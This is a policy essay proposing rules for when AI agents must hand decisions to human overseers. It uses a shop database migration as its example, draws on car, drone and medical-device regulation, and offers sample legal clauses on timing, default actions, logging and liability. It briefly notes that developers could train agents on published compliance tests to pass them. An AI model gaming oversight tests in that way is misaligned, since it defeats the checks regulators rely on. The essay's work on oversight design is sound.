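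### Moving a shop's database

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new database. At 14:00 it will have to pause so that the owner can decide which of two conflicting customer lists to keep. During the pause, the shop's website can queue new orders, but after 40 minutes the queue is full and the shop starts to lose orders. The owner needs 12 minutes to notice the request, 10 to understand it and 5 to decide. If the owner calls off the move, the agent needs 15 minutes to restore the old database. These numbers are invented.

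The four times add up to 42 minutes, two more than the shop can wait. If the agent called the owner when the pause began at 14:00, it might not finish restoring the old database until 14:42. It must therefore call by 13:58 or ask the owner before it starts the move.

Regulation 157 uses the same method for planned events such as motorway exits. The car counts back from a known point and assumes that the driver will never respond.

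| | Car approaching an exit at 130 km/h | Agent moving the database |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | The exit | 14:40, when the queue is full |
| Time for the default action | About 9 s to brake to a standstill | 15 min to restore the old database |
| Time for the person | At least 10 s | 27 min |
| Latest time to call | About 19 s before the car must have stopped | 13:58, 42 min before the limit |

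If the owner has not answered by 14:25, the agent has to start restoring the old database, just as the car has to start braking. The regulation sets the car's ten seconds, but the agent's 27 minutes depend on the task and the person.

The method works less well for surprises. If the agent discovers damaged records halfway through the move, it has to pause immediately and cannot call the owner two minutes beforehand. It can still restore the old database in time by starting 25 minutes into the pause, but the owner has two minutes less than they need to decide. The agent could avoid many such surprises by first moving a copy of the database, because it would find the damaged records while waiting was still harmless.

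Advance notice also helps. One of the October 2026 proposals on automated vehicles would separate a message telling the user to prepare from the start of the handoff, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The shop's agent could tell the owner at noon that it would need a decision at about 14:00. If this reduced the notice time from 12 minutes to two, the total would fall to 32 minutes and the agent could safely call at 14:00. But the early message should not count as the request, because the owner cannot yet see the conflicting lists.

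The result depends heavily on whose notice time goes into the sum. If 12 minutes is an average, many owners will take longer, and experiments with drivers show that the slowest people can take much longer than average. Suppose one owner in 20 takes more than 90 minutes to notice a message. To allow 90 minutes, the agent would have to call 80 minutes before the pause. It would do better to ask before starting the move and wait for an answer. If several agents share an overseer, the sum must also include the time a request spends in the queue.

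The condition gives sensible results at the extremes. An agent drafting an email can wait indefinitely, so it needs no deadline. An agent about to publish a secret has to ask first, because no amount of time afterward is enough to reverse publication.

The developer can measure how long users take to notice and answer requests and test how long reversal takes, but only the shop knows when lost orders become a serious problem. A developer that wanted fewer interruptions might assume an unrealistically long waiting time, so the rule should treat an unknown waiting time as zero.

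For example, a clause could read, "Before it starts a step that it may have to leave unfinished, the agent shall establish that a person would have time to notice and understand a request, decide, and have the step reversed before serious harm is likely to begin. If the agent cannot establish this, it shall obtain a person's decision before it starts."

### Readiness check

The car's readiness check hardly transfers to AI agents. An agent's user may reasonably be asleep or at work, and monitoring their alertness through a phone camera would be intrusive. Instead, before it starts to move the database, the agent could ask the owner to confirm that they will be reachable from 13:58 until 14:25.

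A person who can be reached may not be ready to decide. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that a driver who looks at the road may still not be mentally ready to drive. The October proposals would also require the driver to respond appropriately to the handoff. A comparable test for an AI agent might require the owner to choose between two described outcomes, such as keeping the January list or the March list, without offering an "approve" button that the owner could press by reflex.

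> *Illustrative clause:* Before starting a step that it cannot safely leave unfinished, the agent shall obtain confirmation that a person with the authority and knowledge to decide will be available. If nobody confirms this, the agent shall not start the step.

Another of the October proposals should not be applied to AI agents. It would let a car that relies on a fallback user start a handoff at the user's request only if the car can assess that user as available. That makes sense on a motorway, where somebody has to drive. But stopping an agent usually leaves no task that somebody must take over at once, so a user should be able to stop it without an availability check. The agent should stop making changes immediately and then, if its work is half finished, offer to undo it.

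### Default action

Automated insulin pumps are a better model than cars, because they default to a reduced version of the task that the user has partly set up in advance. Drones offer another precedent. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) describes criteria that the FAA had proposed for larger uncrewed aircraft. A drone that lost contact with its remote pilot would have to "automatically execute a predetermined action".

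Agents would need a different predetermined action for each kind of step. An agent can hold a rejection email until morning, but it should reverse a half-finished database move, and it might keep ordering stock at last month's quantities. In every case, it should not take an action while waiting for a decision on it. Singapore's framework already recommends this default when supervisors are unreachable.

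A law should also cover answers that arrive late. Suppose the owner approves the database move at 15:10, half an hour after the agent restored the old database. The agent should not resume the move based on that approval, because new orders have come in and the request described a situation that no longer exists. The October proposals would require a car to tell its user promptly that a handoff had ended and why, and the same rule would work equally well for agents.

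> *Illustrative clause:* An agent shall not treat silence as approval. If the user does not respond within the time allowance, the agent shall carry out the default action declared for that step, tell the user what it has done, and make a new request before it resumes.

### Confirmation

The fingerprint or face scan for a Dot's purchase is a good way to confirm who approved it. A law also has to specify what an approval covers. If an owner approves a $4,000 payment to a supplier, the agent should not be able to use that approval for $4,400 or for a different bank account.

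When the person takes control as well as making a decision, one rule for cars could apply almost unchanged. After a handoff, an automated car may not switch to a lesser form of assistance that keeps steering. An agent should likewise stop editing a document once its user has taken over, or the two may undo each other's changes. The gradual transfer proposed for cars in October could work for a long document, which an agent could hand over one section at a time, but not for a payment, which is either sent or not.

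> *Illustrative clause:* An approval shall apply only to the action, amount and recipient shown in the request, and the agent shall ask again if any of these changes. While a person has control of a file or an account, the agent shall not change it.

### Record

An agent's log could record the time and reason for each handoff, as Regulation 157 requires, and prevent users from deleting entries, as medical alarm logs do. It should also record the delivery of a handoff request separately from the person's response. These models would need changing mainly because an agent's work may pass through several companies, each with its own records. Interface proposes logging agents' decisions and handoffs, and mentions "agent IDs" as a way to trace responsibility. If the retailer and the payment company in the story of the unwanted shirt had stored the same task number, an investigator could have matched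 the charge to the instruction not to buy.

Regulators also need to know how many tasks an agent has done, because 50 unanswered requests for a person to intervene would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but might be excellent in ten million. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that companies should report the miles their automated systems had driven, because safety is hard to judge from crash counts alone. It also wanted crash reports to show whether the system had asked a person to intervene or had begun to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

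> *Illustrative clause:* The developer shall record when each request was sent, delivered and answered, what the request displayed, and what the agent then did. The developer shall label these records with an identifier that it also gives to every outside service involved in the task.

Such a log would contain private messages and financial details, so the law would have to limit who could read it and how long companies could keep it.

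### Allocation of responsibility

The British Act is the most developed model, but its deadline for the user to take over should not apply to AI agents, because an agent's user may never have seen the request. Under Interface's condition, responsibility returns only to a user who is "able (and required) to intervene", so it would not return to a user who had not seen the request.

> *Illustrative clause:* A person who approves an action is responsible for it only to the extent that the request allowed them to judge it. If nobody answers the request and the agent acts anyway, the developer is responsible for any resulting harm.

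A victim should not have to wait while the developer and the user argue over what a handoff request made clear. Interface suggests specialised insurance that would pay the victim before responsibility is settled, as British motor insurance does for automated cars.

### Three ways to regulate

A government could write these requirements as fixed numbers, ask each developer for a safety case, or impose a general duty and leave the details to standards for each industry.

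| Form | Closest existing model | What the authority checks | Main problem for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed numbers | The ten-second wait in Regulation 157 | Whether the product meets the number | The right number differs from task to task |
| Safety case | The 2026 rules for automated vehicles | Whether evidence supports the developer's argument | It needs a skilled and independent judge |
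| General duty with industry standards | Autopilots and medical alarms | Whether the company followed the standard or did as well another way | A general-purpose agent may belong to no industry |

Fixed numbers are easy to enforce. Borson and Xu observe that rules prescribing a particular technical solution are relatively simple to define and check but adapt badly when technology changes. Rules that specify an outcome adapt better but are harder to verify. A few requirements for agents could still be fixed because they do not depend on the task. For example, a rule could require an agent to wait for confirmation that its message arrived, and compliance would be a yes-or-no question.

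A safety case suits the time allowance better. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews the safety case for automated vehicles under the 2026 UN regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the parallel global text, depending on the country. Regulators are also expected to audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The developer of the shop's agent might claim that 95% of small-business owners notice a request within 12 minutes. It would have to support this claim with records from real owners, including records of requests sent at night.

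Consumer Reports warns that, without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its product is safe enough. It also wants manufacturers that submit safety cases to remain subject to ordinary safety standards. The warning about independent evaluation applies strongly to agents, which currently need no authorisation before release. Interface asks whether the most autonomous agents should need authorisation in high-risk or open-ended settings, but does not answer the question.

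Industry standards could supply figures that a general law cannot. Banks know how long they have to recall a payment, and hospitals know how long a patient can wait for a prescription. Borson and Xu add that voluntary standards can gain legal force when a government incorporates them into a regulation or a court uses them to decide whether a company was negligent. But an agent that both books travel and screens job applicants would fall under several standards or none.

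A combination seems best. The law itself could set the requirements that apply to every task, such as confirmed delivery and the rule that silence never counts as approval, and state the time condition as a general duty. Industry standards could then set safe waiting times in industries with enough experience. Only developers whose agents can cause serious harm would need to submit a safety case. The law could require other developers only to publish how quickly users respond, much as makers of medical alarms must disclose long delays.

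### Who could test compliance?

Some tests are simple enough for an independent laboratory to run on any agent. The laboratory could block the user's phone from the network and check whether the agent detects that its request has not arrived. It could also start a task, leave the agent's request unanswered, and check whether the default action finishes before the declared waiting time runs out.

The second test needs no human participants, because the simulated user does nothing. A laboratory could repeat it thousands of times, which researchers could not do with drivers. If an agent completed about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the failure rate in those conditions was below one in 1,000. It would learn little about conditions it had not tested.

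Developers may also design their systems just to pass the test. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental transport organisation ITF, warns that carmakers may tailor their systems to known test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and choose them at random. Tests for agents probably need this even more, because a developer could train a model on published test tasks.

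Testing with real people is the only way to tell whether the time allowance is long enough and whether requests are clear. An authority could compare the time a developer's safety case assumes users take to notice a request with the times recorded in the developer's logs, looking at the slowest users as well as the average. It could also inspect the results of planted requests that users should refuse. If a developer assumed that an owner would notice a request within 12 minutes, but the owner usually took 50, the developer would have to change the agent or the assumption.

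Testing has to continue after release, because developers update agents often. The 2026 vehicle rules require audited safety management throughout the life of an automated driving system, according to UN News (2026). ITF recommends that authorities also require reports of safety-relevant incidents, including disengagements of automation during test operation. It adds that data on near misses may be useful. ETSC complains that no central EU agency monitors crashes involving assisted and automated driving. An agent law would have the same gap if every developer kept its own records and nobody combined them.

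Near misses could reveal problems before anyone suffers a loss. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation on warning signs in driving data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A similar warning sign for AI agents might be the share of answers to an agent's requests that arrive in the last few minutes before the default action. If that share rose after an update, the new requests might be harder to understand.

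It is less clear who would employ the testers. ITF notes that private companies hold most of the relevant skills and that public authorities will find it hard to build their own. A government could accredit private laboratories, as European countries do for the bodies that assess riskier medical devices. The laboratories would need protection from commercial pressure, because developers could otherwise choose the most lenient one.

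### Do rules transfer between fields?

Borson and Xu argue that each field's existing rules will probably shape the governance of autonomous machines more than any common system will. They expect governments to regulate self-driving cars largely like cars and medical AI largely like medical devices, because changing an established system is expensive. They accept that some principles extend across fields and expect governments to attempt general rules for AI too, but think these will borrow from existing rules. They compared aviation, motor vehicles and medical devices in the United States and Europe, and then considered how American regulators might turn one principle, that a machine should fail safely, into quite different rules for engineers. The FAA would probably specify the required result and check it before certifying an aircraft. The Department of Transportation might instead tell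 carmakers to fit more than one type of sensor and let them certify their own vehicles.

Experience with automated driving supports the view that rules are hard to transfer between technologies. A March 2026 report to the UN's vehicle forum listed 93 proposals to amend existing regulations to fit automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If car rules need this many changes to cover automated cars, they would probably need many more to cover software agents. Interface acknowledges that cars differ from agents because they pose a direct risk to life and operate in a more bounded domain.

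Borson and Xu's argument is mainly a prediction about what regulators will do, and they accept that the result may not be the best available. They say their approach works less well for technologies with no existing equivalent. In that case, judges may have to develop the law one lawsuit at a time, or regulators may impose familiar requirements that do not fit, such as constant involvement by a human operator. California's stalled proposal to require human approval of every action of an infrastructure system shows what such a requirement might look like. Borson and Xu suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a new technology under supervision without meeting every existing rule.

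General-purpose agents fairly clearly lack a regulatory tradition of their own. The best answer to the objection is to transfer the questions and let each field set its own numbers. For example, every field has to decide what happens when nobody responds, but only a hospital can say how long a patient can wait. This approach is unproven, because no government has yet applied one handoff rule across several fields. A trial with a few kinds of agent, such as those that make payments and those that change databases, would provide better evidence than further comparison with cars.

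### Would small businesses bear the cost?

A shop with three employees cannot write a safety case or appoint someone to answer requests all night. Interface reports that some scholars expect stricter liability to deter smaller firms, though it says conclusive evidence is limited. It also notes that liability might encourage research into safety features.

Most of the duties in the sample clauses fall on the developer, which can spread the cost over all its customers. The shop would have to say who can make decisions and how long it can manage without its database. The developer could supply cautious defaults for owners who don't know.

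The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered a similar division for automated vehicles, in which an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle that uses it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this could avoid repeated assessments for different types of vehicle. But the paper also warns that the requirements may be hard to divide between supplier and manufacturer, that a company might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. An AI agent's developer and a business that connects the agent to unusual software could have the same disputes.

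Small developers would still be at a disadvantage against large ones. Regulators could reduce the burden by scaling it to risk, as the FDA does when it regulates surgical gloves much less strictly than implants. A two-person company whose agent only drafts emails would then need very little paperwork. If its agent could move money, the company would need more evidence, and some small companies might not offer that feature. A law probably could not avoid this without also exempting some of the agents most likely to cause losses.

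### Could a formal handoff make poor oversight look acceptable?

Ben Green's objection to human oversight policies also applies to handoff rules. A developer could comply with every clause, sending each request on time and logging each answer, while users approved nearly everything. The complete log might then make the developer look careful and the users careless. A detailed rule could make this problem worse than a vague one would, because the developer could show a court a longer list of completed steps.

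Better timing of requests would not necessarily stop people from approving dangerous actions, and the evidence from coding agents makes this a serious concern. The 86% of testers who let a clearly dangerous command through were at their computers, paying at least some attention, and had answered the requests.

A law could address part of the problem by making the procedure only a partial defence. The developer would also have to show that the handoff affects outcomes, for example by reporting how often users refuse planted requests. If users rarely refused them, the developer could not count the handoff as a safeguard, and would have to block the action or show that automatic screening made it safe enough.

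> *Illustrative clause:* Following the handoff procedure is not by itself evidence of effective oversight. A developer may rely on a person's decision as a safeguard only if tests with representative users show that people detect and refuse harmful requests often enough to reduce the risk substantially.

People would argue over what "often enough" and "substantially" mean, and the test results would depend on how hard the planted requests were to recognise. A regulator could set the tests itself and publish the results by type of action. Some tests might show that no practical request helps users judge a complicated command, in which case the law should not require a request for that command.
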